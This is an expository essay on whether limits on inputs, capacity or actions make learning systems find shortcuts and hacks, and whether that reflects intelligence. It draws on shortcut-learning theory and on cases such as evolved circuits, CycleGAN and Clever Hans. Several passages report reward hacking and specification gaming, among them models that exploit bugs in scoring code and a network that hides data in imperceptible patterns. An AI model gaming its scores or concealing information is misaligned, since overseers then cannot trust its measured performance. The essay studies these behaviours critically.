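# Do constrained inputs make learning systems find shortcuts and hacks, and is that creativity a sign of intelligence?

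## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A learning system is anything that changes what it does through experience, such as a child, a rat in a maze, or a neural network, which is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts. Such systems sometimes reach a goal by a route that nobody planned. A common belief is that a learner with poor senses, little data or a small memory will invent such routes to get round the shortage, and that this inventiveness is a sign of intelligence. In artificial intelligence (AI), people who hold this belief often add that the inventiveness is the same thing as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the job the score is meant to measure.

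Parts of the belief appear in several different kinds of sources. In *The MacGyver Test*, Sarathy and Scheutz (2017) proposed testing robots on how well they improvise with whatever objects are available, as the hero of a 1980s television series did with paper clips and rubber bands. They called that resourcefulness "a hallmark of human intelligence". A University of Cambridge news release, *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms*, described a network that grew highly connected hubs "to get around the constraints" on it. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them, and wrote that learning algorithms often circumvent constraints or game the system. *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models* (2026) connects constraint, creativity and intelligence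 most explicitly. It treats creativity as growing out of a system's constraints and helping to make intelligence possible, but adds that too much constraint may suppress exploration.

Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg (2019), in *Creativity and Innovation under Constraints*, reviewed 145 studies and noted that the conventional advice in management research is to remove constraints so that creative people can flourish.

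The belief bundles three claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

- Claim A: constraint causes workarounds. A learner finds more unplanned routes to its goal when something limits it than when nothing does.
- Claim B: finding workarounds tracks intelligence. More able learners find more of them, or better ones.
- Claim C: these workarounds are the same phenomenon as reward hacking.

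### How the claims come apart

A could be true and B false if shortage pushes every learner, whatever its ability, to use whatever method is still available. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe rats that seemed to tell subtle colours apart in a maze, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint. They had worked around a sensory limit, but the result shows only that they can smell. Geirhos and colleagues conclude from such cases that machine learning researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result.

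B could also be true while A is false. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. A learner could find such a solution through ability alone, without being short of anything.

C can also be true without A. Dharna and colleagues hold that a single process, optimisation towards a higher score, yields both breakthroughs and exploits. If they are right, ingenious solutions and hacks share a cause, but that cause is the optimisation. Missing information is certainly not required. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code but, when asked, correctly answered that users would not want this.

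A could also hold while C fails. Dharna and colleagues report that the physicist Mario Krenn gave a search program a restricted set of optical parts, and it returned a design he had thought impossible with those parts. Whatever role the restriction played, this was not a hack, because the objective was sound and the design worked.

### Limits on inputs, on capacity and on actions

We have to define "constraint" before we can vary it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) describes a task as an exchange in which the task presents a situation, the learner's program returns a response, and a scoring function returns a score and some feedback. Situations come from a fixed set of possible inputs, and responses come from a fixed set of possible outputs. For a robot, these sets might be everything its sensors can register and everything its motors can do.

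An input constraint limits what reaches the learner, as when it lacks a sense, gets noisy or partial data, or has fewer examples, less feedback or fewer materials. A capacity limit restricts how much the learner can store or compute between input and response, for instance by giving a network fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) or a shorter memory. An action limit restricts which responses the learner can make. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) makes much the same division, listing sensing, actuation, memory and compute as separate bottlenecks on what an agent can learn.

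These kinds of limits are easy to confuse. In the Cambridge network, long connections were harder to build than short ones. That limited the learner's internal wiring, not its data, so the hubs don't show what happens when data are scarce. Limits on actions can even work against claim A by removing a surprising solution the system has already found. In one of the cases that Dharna and colleagues collected, an AI controller held the hot plasma in a fusion reactor steady by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine. The engineers then removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and it held the plasma steady without the strain.

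Capacity also has to be judged against the task. In traditional reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, the environment has a bounded size and the agent can always grow larger than it, so in principle the agent is unconstrained. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) contrasts this with a setting in which limited capacity does constrain the agent, so it does best if it never stops adapting. A network of a given size may therefore be too small for one problem and more than large enough for another, and its parameter count alone does not show that it was constrained.

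Materials are hard to classify because a smaller toolkit limits both what a learner receives and what it can do. Acar and colleagues class them as inputs, along with time, money and staff. They separate input constraints from process constraints, which fix the steps people must follow, and output constraints, which fix what the result must contain or achieve. They think part of the conflict in their field comes from researchers studying different types of constraint under one name. An output constraint is part of the goal, so changing it alters what counts as success but not the means available to the learner.

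Unlike a limit, which holds whatever the learner does, a rule is something the designer wants the learner to follow but the learner can break. Many of the constraints in Dharna and colleagues' collection are rules, some of them unwritten. Breaking one may well be a hack, but it isn't evidence that shortage makes learners inventive.

### Workarounds, shortcuts and hacks

Suppose a farm trains a robot arm to put ripe tomatoes into a crate. The true objective is a crate full of ripe tomatoes. Training requires a numerical score, so the farm mounts a colour sensor over the crate and gives the arm a point whenever something red passes under it. These points are the proxy reward, the measure the arm trains on. To save money, the farm fits the arm with a black-and-white camera, which is an input constraint.

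Without colour information, the arm might learn to squeeze each tomato and keep the soft ones. This is a workaround, an unplanned route to a goal, and it serves the farm well because most soft tomatoes are ripe.

Now suppose that the pickers who supplied the training fruit always laid the ripe tomatoes on the left of the belt. The arm could learn to take whatever lies on the left. It would do splendidly on further deliveries from the same pickers, and then a new picker would load the belt the other way round and the crate would fill with green fruit. This too is an unplanned route, but it is also a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues: a rule that works on the training data and on new data of the same kind, and fails when the data change systematically. (A rule that fails even on new data of the same kind is ordinary overfitting.)

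In their toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the category. Shape, location or the number of white pixels would each have been enough to classify the training images, and nothing in those images favoured shape, the rule people would use. The network received the whole image, so a learner can take a shortcut even when no input is missing.

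A third possibility is that the arm picks up a tomato that has just earned a point and waves it back and forth under the sensor, earning more points while the crate stays empty. This is a hack, a workaround that satisfies the stated measure without achieving its purpose. For models that write code, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines a hack as a solution that scores high on the tests used in training and low on a fuller set that measures the intended task. Krakovna and colleagues use the term specification gaming for behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the system gains proxy reward at the expense of the true objective, although many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

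The shortcut and the hack differ in whether the score reveals the failure. When the new picker arrives, the arm that relies on the left-hand rule loses both tomatoes and points, so the farmer can see from the score that something has failed. The waving arm keeps scoring points, so the farmer gets no such warning.

Waving would also score just as well with a colour camera. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking to the way complicated human aims are reduced to a simple score, so that very different behaviours get the same score. On this account, the score leaves out information, even though the learner's inputs may be complete.

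### Creativity and two senses of intelligence

Psychologists mostly define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) calls the standard definition. The philosopher Margaret Boden adds that it must be surprising, and *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) applies these three criteria to AI. New means new to the creator, so Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first, and a learning system that rediscovers an old trick can be creative too. Tests of people usually measure the narrower ability of divergent thinking, which means giving many varied or original answers to an open question, such as what a brick could be used for.

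Whether a hack is creative depends on what "valuable" means. Squeezing tomatoes is valuable on any reading. Waving one under a sensor is worth nothing to the farm, but the philosopher Paisley Livingston requires only that a creative product be an effective means to its intended end, good or bad. If the end is to score points, waving is very effective. Other philosophers require that an agent made the product, which is why a snowflake doesn't count as creative. On that view, a trained network can be creative only if it counts as an agent. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, and concede that there is no objective way to tell them apart.

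Intelligence has at least two senses that matter here. One is general ability, which the researchers Legg and Hutter summarized in 2007, from some 70 definitions, as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted by Chollet). Batteries of tests measure this approximately in people, and benchmarks (standard sets of problems) measure it more roughly in AI models.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard the generalisation was. Of two systems with the same initial knowledge and the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. He argues that skill alone reveals little about a system, because a developer can produce it at any one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He does not present this as the "one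 true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

Chollet's definition makes claim B partly true before anyone runs an experiment, because fewer examples and less feedback are less experience. Suppose two arms have the same built-in knowledge and practise on the same hundred tomatoes. If only one discovers squeezing and goes on to sort new fruit well, it has gained more skill from the same experience, so it is more intelligent by this definition. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) observe that Chollet's account of general intelligence, as putting together new programs on the spot for tasks never seen before, already describes creativity.

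The definition makes B true only up to a point. The left-hand rule shows little intelligence because it fails in new situations. An arm that the farm had programmed to squeeze would show none by squeezing, since it started with the answer. One trick on one task also shows little, because the definition covers a range of tasks. But Chollet measures skill by the task's scoring function, so the arm's waving counts as skill if the faulty sensor is that function. For B to be a finding about learners rather than a consequence of wording, researchers have to measure general ability on tasks other than the one where the workaround appeared.

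### The comparison that each claim needs

A test of claim A should compare the same learner with and without the constraint, on the same task and with the same objective. It should count failures as well as the successes that came by an unplanned route. If only successes were counted and the constraint blocked the planned route, every success would be a workaround, and A would come out true of any learner that succeeded at all. For example, the test should count how many of a hundred arms with black-and-white cameras found any way to pick ripe fruit, and how many arms with colour cameras discovered squeezing even though they didn't need it.

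A test may also need more than two levels of constraint. Acar and colleagues propose an inverted U, in which some constraint helps creativity and a lot hurts it. If so, two studies could correctly reach opposite answers because one compared no constraint with a little and the other compared a little with a lot.

Claim B is about learners of different ability under the same constraint. It is hard to constrain learners equally because they differ in what they already know. If the task is to judge whether tomatoes are ripe without seeing their colour, a person who happens to know that ripe tomatoes are soft is hardly constrained, and may seem cleverer than someone who has never handled one.

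To test claim C, researchers have to vary the constraint and the flaw in the objective separately. In the tomato shed, this takes four groups of arms. Half the arms get the black-and-white camera and half get the colour one. Within each half, some train on the sensor that waving can fool, and the rest train on a score that someone awards after looking in the crate. If arms trained on the sensor wave with either camera, and arms without colour squeeze with either score, then hacks and workarounds have different causes and C is wrong. If removing colour causes both behaviours and fixing the score stops both, C looks much more plausible. The result could also fall in between, with arms that lack colour waving more often because sorting properly is harder for them. The constraint would then add to the hacking without being necessary for it.

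## What theory predicts for a learner with limited capacity or limited information

Suppose a learner must guess a label from four bits. Three of the bits are independent coin flips, and the label is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The fourth bit agrees with the label 90% of the time.

A learner that can read only one bit scores highest, at 90%, by reading the fourth. A single coin flip is useless because the other two are as likely to reverse the answer as to leave it unchanged. Reading two bits doesn't raise the score, because two flips are useless without the third, and one flip adds no information to the fourth bit. Only a learner that can read three bits can compute the parity and score 100%.

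Here is how the two learners do when the bits change:

| Situation | Reads one bit | Reads three bits |
|---|---|---|
| All four bits available | 90% | 100% |
| Fourth bit deleted | 50% | 100% |
| Fourth bit turns random after training | 50% | 100% |
| One coin flip deleted | 90% | 90% |

The limit on reading leads to a shortcut here only because the fourth bit gives the learner a usable cue in a single bit. Without it, the one-bit reader can only guess.

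Deleting an input can remove a shortcut, but it can also lead a learner to use one. If a coin flip is missing, for example, no learner can compute the parity, and the three-bit reader uses the fourth bit instead. We can't predict the effect of having fewer inputs without knowing which input was deleted.

The example is also a reason to be cautious about claim A. The limit caused the one-bit reader to reach a decent score in an unplanned way, but picking the best of four bits is hardly an invention. The three-bit reader could have used the fourth bit too, but it had a better option.

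### Limited storage and the information bottleneck

A learner may be able to read everything but have little room to store it. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, worked out what such a learner should keep. One of their examples is speech, where a transcript is far smaller than a recording but preserves every word.

Call the input X, the thing to be predicted Y, and the stored code T. The mutual information I(T; X) is the number of bits that the code reveals about the input, and I(T; Y) is the number of bits it reveals about the thing to be predicted. The best code makes this quantity as small as possible:

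I(T; X) − β · I(T; Y)

The number β sets how much a bit of useful information is worth compared with a bit of storage. When β is zero, the best code is the same for every input, so it stores nothing. As β grows, the best code becomes more detailed.

This theory doesn't predict that a tight limit on storage lets only the crudest cue through. In the parity example, a learner that stores the fourth bit uses one bit of storage and gains about 0.53 bits of information about the label. A learner that computes the parity and stores the result also uses one bit of storage but gains a full bit of information, so the parity is the better thing to store however heavily storage is penalized.

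Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved a general version of this. Whenever the input completely determines the label, a code that passes on the label is optimal across the whole range of trade-offs. When the code has too little capacity for the full label, one optimal code sends the true label some of the time and a fixed symbol the rest of the time, so the shortcut never does better.

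The formula penalizes storage but not computation, even though something has to compute the label before the learner can store it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) addresses this by counting only the information that a given class of predictors can extract. An encrypted message may contain an enemy's complete plans, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Likewise, the three coin flips completely determine the label, but the one-bit reader can't use them. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), how much information is usable depends on the learner's expressiveness and built-in preferences as well as on the data.

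Compression and shortcuts sometimes occur together. Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, trained networks to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, after adding a small white patch to every even digit in the training set. The information that the network's code carried about the image rose at first, then dropped sharply as the network came to rely on the patch, and from then on its errors on clean images grew. But the experiment didn't limit the network's storage. The patch made a very short code sufficient, so the shortcut probably caused the compression and not the reverse. Testing whether compression causes shortcuts would require limiting the storage directly. The measurements also come from an idealisation in which networks are infinitely wide.

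### Which rule is easy to learn

If storage doesn't determine which rule a network learns, the difficulty of computing and learning each rule might. Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary network training to favor simple rules, even when more complex rules fit the data equally well or better.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how strong this tendency can get. Each example was a set of 50 numbers. A single threshold on one number separated the two classes with 95% accuracy. Any of the other 49 could separate them perfectly, but only with six thresholds, because the classes alternated in seven bands. The networks scored about 95% on new examples. When the researchers scrambled the easy number, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks had ignored all 49 perfect cues. When the researchers removed the easy number before training,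 networks of the same designs reached 100% with the same amount of data.

This result matches the example of the deleted fourth bit, and it shows that real networks can learn shortcuts even when they have ample capacity. In a related test, a network with 2,000 hidden units still relied on the simplest cue alone. Another test used images with a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

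One mechanism behind this is gradient starvation, a term introduced in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly and slightly adjusts their internal numbers to reduce the error. If one cue is quick to learn, the network soon uses it to get most examples right. Those examples then produce little error, so they do little to make the network learn slower cues.

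*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines starvation exactly: one cue starves another if strengthening the first weakens the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with two cues of unequal strength whose learning is linked. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two crescents of points. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a narrow gap let a nearly straight cut separate the classes, the network stopped using the vertical direction almost entirely. Training for longer didn't reverse this, but penalizing overconfident outputs did, with no change to the network's size or inputs.

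Starvation isn't always harmful. If the dominant cue still works on new data, ignoring the weaker ones protects the network from overfitting.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested a larger version of the parity puzzle. The label was the parity of ten bits, and the parity of four other bits agreed with it 90% of the time. A network with 100 hidden units learned the four-bit parity before the ten-bit parity. Given unlimited fresh data, networks eventually learned the true rule even when the two parities agreed 99% of the time.

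Their analysis shows that the delay arises because the push towards the true rule weakens once the network has learned the shortcut. If λ is the rate of agreement, the push shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) of what it would otherwise be, which is 36% at 90% agreement and about 4% at 99%.

Capacity matters here because units that have learned the shortcut tend to keep encoding it, which makes them unavailable for the true rule. Qiu and colleagues infer that a small network may therefore never learn the true rule. A capacity limit could favour shortcuts in this way, but only when an easily learned cue is present, and they derive the result from a simplified network.

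### The opposite prediction: limits force general rules

According to an old argument, limits should make learners better at generalising. A learner with plenty of capacity can memorise its training examples and learn nothing else, so limiting its capacity forces it to find some regularity in them or fail.

We can make the argument precise by measuring each rule's length as the number of bits needed to write it down. At most 2^k rules are k bits long or shorter, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, so short rules are scarce. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of getting m random examples all right. The chance that at least one such rule of k bits or less gets them all right is therefore at most 2^k · (1 − ε)^m.

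Bounds of this type are called Occam bounds, after the principle of preferring simple explanations. If a rule of 20 bits fits 1,000 random examples perfectly, we can be 99% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 2% of new cases. For a rule of 200 bits, the bound rises to about 13%.

But the guarantee covers only new cases of the same kind. "Take whatever lies on the left" is a very short rule that would pass this test easily until the new picker arrived at the tomato shed. A limit on length rules out memorising but still allows a shortcut like this one. A learner also doesn't have to be small to prefer short rules. Larger networks often favour simple solutions even though they can express complicated ones, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025).

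Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, bring the two predictions together. They treat learning as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost:

total cost = L + N · D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of bits per example lost because the rule predicts imperfectly. With few examples, L matters most, so the shortest rule is best even if it is inaccurate. As the number of examples grows, D matters more, and a longer rule becomes better if it is accurate enough to make up for its length.

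In the parity example, copying the fourth bit takes about 0.47 more bits per label than using the parity rule. If the parity rule took 30 more bits to describe, the shortcut would give the shorter total description until there were about 64 examples. A shortage of data, which is an input constraint, therefore favours the shortcut here.

More data does not always help, however. Marty and colleagues also consider complicated cues that are very predictive in training but unreliable elsewhere. They tested networks on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. In one setting, the digit's colour was an easily learned but unreliable cue, and networks relied on it when they had little data. In another, the images carried watermarks that predicted the label well, but only for a learner that memorised many arbitrary patterns. Reliance on the digit's shape peaked there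 at a moderate amount of data, and with still more data the networks relied on the watermarks instead. Limiting data can therefore keep a learner from picking up an unreliable rule that takes more data to learn.

The theory predicted the amounts of data at which networks would switch rules, and its predictions correlated at 0.976 with the observed amounts across the different set-ups. That is impressive, but the researchers estimated each rule's description length from how quickly a network learns it, so "simple" here partly means "quick for this network to learn". The candidate rules also used entirely separate cues, which is rare in real data.

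### When a limit makes a learner discover more

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best formal support for claim A. It defines epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Roughly, epiplexity is the size of the program inside the model that compresses the data best within that limit.

In one experiment, a network had to predict a sequence generated from a table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each other symbol. With the whole table, the network only needed to look up the odds, and with none of it, the network only needed to estimate them from the sequence so far. When part of the table was hidden, it had to learn both methods, and epiplexity was highest. This is an inverted U like the one Acar and colleagues proposed for people. The network learned to estimate the odds even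 though the program that generated the data never did so.

Finzi and colleagues also limited computation. They trained networks to predict a row of cells that keeps updating by a simple rule. A network with enough computing power can apply the rule repeatedly, which takes only a short program. A network without enough needs a rich workaround, in which it learns which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide.

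Even here, the most constrained networks did not learn the most structure. The amount they learned increased with computing power until brute force became possible, then dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues call this uncommon, and expect that with natural data more computation will usually reveal more structure. A larger internal program also isn't necessarily better, since brute force gave the exact answer.

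### Theories that make limits central to intelligence

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that three limits explain familiar features of the human mind. People have limited time, so they must learn from little data, which requires strong built-in expectations. They have limited computation, so they break problems into parts. Their communication is also limited because they cannot copy one brain's contents into another, so they need language, teaching and institutions.

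Griffiths illustrates limited computation with the Rubik's cube. Computers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, never more than 20 moves, but those solutions are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. Their methods fit in a short booklet and work through subgoals, such as finishing one side.

Griffiths argues that subgoals are a consequence of limited computation and not a necessary part of intelligence, because a system with enough computation could plan straight to the end. He says machines without human limits may have a "different flavor of intelligence", but he doesn't argue that they would be less intelligent. His conclusion is therefore narrower than the idea that constraint produces intelligence.

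Griffiths's 2019 talk *Humans* describes the principle behind this work, which he calls resource rationality. A rational agent should use the method of thinking that best balances the expected value of its actions against the computation required. By this standard, a bias can be sensible. Someone deciding whether to play Russian roulette by imagining random outcomes might need to imagine dozens to be nearly sure of including a death. It's quicker to think of extreme outcomes more often than they happen. A person who does this overestimates how common shark attacks and plane crashes are, but makes fewer fatal mistakes when deciding in a few seconds.

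Resource rationality is a measure of how well an agent uses the resources it has, and it gives no reason to reduce them. If we relax an agent's limits, it can still use every method it could use before, so its best available method can't get worse.

Real learners don't always find the best available method. The networks of Shah and colleagues did worse with the easy number than without it. A constraint can therefore improve a learner's performance by removing an input that leads it to a worse method. But someone has to know which input to remove, since deleting one of the coin flips would have hurt performance.

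In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues calculated how an ideal agent behaves as its capacity shrinks. Capacity is the number of bits the agent can keep about its situation. The agent starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and a reward appears at one of two places. As capacity fell, the agent's behaviour always moved further from the best possible. If one reward was easier to reach, the agent specialised in it. If the two were equally easy, it hedged between them. When the rewards lay in opposite corners, the most complex case, a severely limited agent moved almost at random.

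The AI researcher Pei Wang goes further than Griffiths and defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. The lookup table for the Rubik's cube would presumably not count as intelligent, however short its solutions. The definition requires scarcity but doesn't rank systems by how scarce their resources are, so halving a system's memory makes it more intelligent only if it somehow adapts better afterwards.

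The near-random agent in the grid is unpredictable, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues that unpredictability alone is not creativity. A million-to-one accident is surprising, but nobody calls it creative. In his example, setting fire to fuel inside a carriage is creative if the carriage then drives off, but stupid if it explodes. He argues that effective search produces creative solutions, which score very well on some goal but which an observer would have looked for late or never.

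On that account, a constraint can make a solution look more creative without making the learner better at searching. The robot arm that squeezes tomatoes looks ingenious because an observer might have thought of squeezing last. Whether the arm discovers squeezing still depends on how well it searches, and losing the colour camera does not improve its search.

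## Reported cases of surprising workarounds in machines and animals

In the best-known stories of inventive machines, the surprising behavior often seems to have been caused by something other than a constraint, such as a score that rewarded the wrong thing or a source of information that nobody had noticed. The stories usually include a constraint as well, and the original reports are detailed enough to check whether it produced the surprise.

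### Circuits without the usual parts

Several of these cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which start with random candidate solutions, then repeatedly score them and copy the better ones with random changes.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes using an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. An engineer would normally time the tones with a clock, or with resistors and capacitors outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit had to fit in 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, while a single cycle of either tone lasted at least tens of thousands of times as long. Many people thought such a circuit was impossible.

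A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The program loaded 50 such strings into the real chip one at a time, measured how well each circuit's output voltage separated the tones, and bred the next 50 strings mainly from the best. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether it still did its job. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no wired route to the output. They must have affected the others in another way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

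The missing clock was an input constraint because it left fewer materials to work with, and it ruled out the standard method. But Thompson had also dropped the rules that engineers follow to keep circuits predictable, such as dividing them into modules, and he credits that freedom for the circuit's small size. He ran no version with a clock, so we can't tell how much of the odd design came from the missing clock and how much from dropping the rules.

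Bird and Layzell report a similar experiment in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. The aim was to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, with a target of 25,000 times a second. Layzell supplied ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, but no capacitors, which usually provide the timing. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise.

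Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

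Ten runs with the same parts produced real oscillators, so the lack of capacitors didn't force any circuit to become a radio. The direct causes were the reward for signal strength and the stray radio waves. The lack of capacitors contributed indirectly, because Layzell loosened the scoring to compensate for the difficulty of the task with those parts.

The real oscillators are better evidence for claim A than the radio. They oscillated without the usual timing part, and Bird and Layzell could not fully explain how. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, so the circuits evidently depended on quirks of individual components.

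### Networks and programs without the full picture

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes two neural networks trained together on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, and the other turned the map back into a photograph. Training rewarded both maps that looked real and final photographs that matched the originals. These demands conflict because photographs with different roofs and trees can correspond to the same map.

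The researchers noticed that a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly in the reconstruction, although the map showed the roof as plain grey. When they increased the map's contrast, they saw a faint, fine-grained pattern. The first network was storing the missing details in this faint pattern, and the second was reading them. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, invisible to the eye, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction.

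Chu and colleagues attribute this workaround to two causes. The network had to produce a matching photograph, and maps hold less information than photographs. The limit on information therefore contributed, but it did so because the objective required details that a map without hidden data could not provide. They proposed giving the map an extra channel where the network could store those details openly. Training networks with and without that channel would be close to the comparison needed to test claim A, but they left it for future work.

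*A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (2013) describes another case with a real sensory limit, which is retold in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues evolved small self-copying programs, called digital organisms, that gained energy by following a trail of food and lost some by stepping off it. An organism could sense only the cell it was in, so the researchers expected the best strategy would be to walk one step past the end of the trail and stop.

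One organism did better. On trails that turned right, it counted its steps and turned back without ever leaving the trail.

Counting was useful only because the organism couldn't sense the end of the trail, but only one of the fifty populations that evolved under this limit learned to count. The count also worked only on the trails where the organism had evolved. When Grabowski and colleagues lengthened a familiar right-turning trail, the organism turned back too early, and on two unfamiliar trails it failed to reproduce.

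### Learners that had all the information they needed

Lehman and colleagues also describe neural networks that had to learn from rewards and punishments which objects were food and which were poison. The answer changed every generation, so the networks could not inherit it. Yet some of the best networks had almost no internal connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every second item. Randomising the order fixed the problem. Nobody had restricted these networks' inputs, and their shortcut relied on an accidental pattern in the data.

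A much older case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that in 1904 seemed to read, do arithmetic and name musical notes, giving most answers by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reports the experiments that explained this. He showed Hans numbers on cards and asked him to tap them out. Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody present knew it.

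Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he couldn't. He was taking his cues from tiny movements. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly without meaning to, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Correct answers earned him bread, carrots or sugar.

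Hans worked around his inability to count by watching the questioner, but he learned to do this with all his senses available. When blinders constrained his input, his performance collapsed. This doesn't show whether a horse trained in blinders from the start would have found another cue, such as a change in the questioner's breathing, because Hans had little time to look for one.

### How often the constraint was the cause

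An input constraint played a part in three of the six cases, and at most an indirect part in a fourth.

| Case | Limit in force | Did an input constraint cause the workaround? | What else did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone circuit | No clock or outside parts | Partly | Physical effects that normal design rules exclude |
| Evolved radio | No capacitors | Indirectly at most | A score that rewarded noise, and stray radio waves |
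| Details hidden in maps | Maps hold less than photographs | Partly | A score that required the lost details |
| Step counter | No way to sense the trail's end | Partly | Repeated exposure to the same few trails |
| Food and poison | None relevant | No | A fixed alternating order |
| Clever Hans | None relevant | No | Questioners' head movements |

I say "partly" based on a judgement about mechanism, because none of those three studies ran the same learner without the limit. The collection contains one rough comparison of that kind, although the limit was on actions. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to find many ways for a robot arm to move a small box. With a working gripper, the arm picked the box up. When they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, the algorithm found ways to hit the box that forced the fingers apart and wedged the box between them. The arm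 with the working gripper didn't need to do this, but nobody reports checking whether it ever did.

### What a collection of stories can show

One well-documented case can prove that something is possible. Thompson's circuit proves that cells with no wired route to the output can still affect it, and his tests narrow down how. But a collection of such cases can't show how often workarounds happen, or whether they happen more often under constraint.

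Lehman and colleagues put out a call for anecdotes on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen story became a co-author. This was a sensible way to preserve first-hand accounts that had mostly spread by word of mouth, but researchers had little reason to submit runs in which the algorithm did what they expected. Lehman and colleagues infer from the number and variety of the stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. That may be true, but 32 stories don't support it without the total number of runs they were drawn from. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would at least provide an estimate.

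Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of specification gaming by April 2020, including a robot arm that flipped over a Lego block instead of stacking it. Their list also leaves out the runs that found no workaround, which the original papers sometimes report. For example, only one population in 50 learned to count steps, far fewer than a reader would guess from the story alone.

Stories also tend to become more striking as people retell them. According to the collection, Thompson's circuit worked only at the specific temperature of his laboratory, but Thompson reports that it worked perfectly across the 10 °C range in which it had evolved. When he moved it to another part of the chip, its score fell by only about 7%, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

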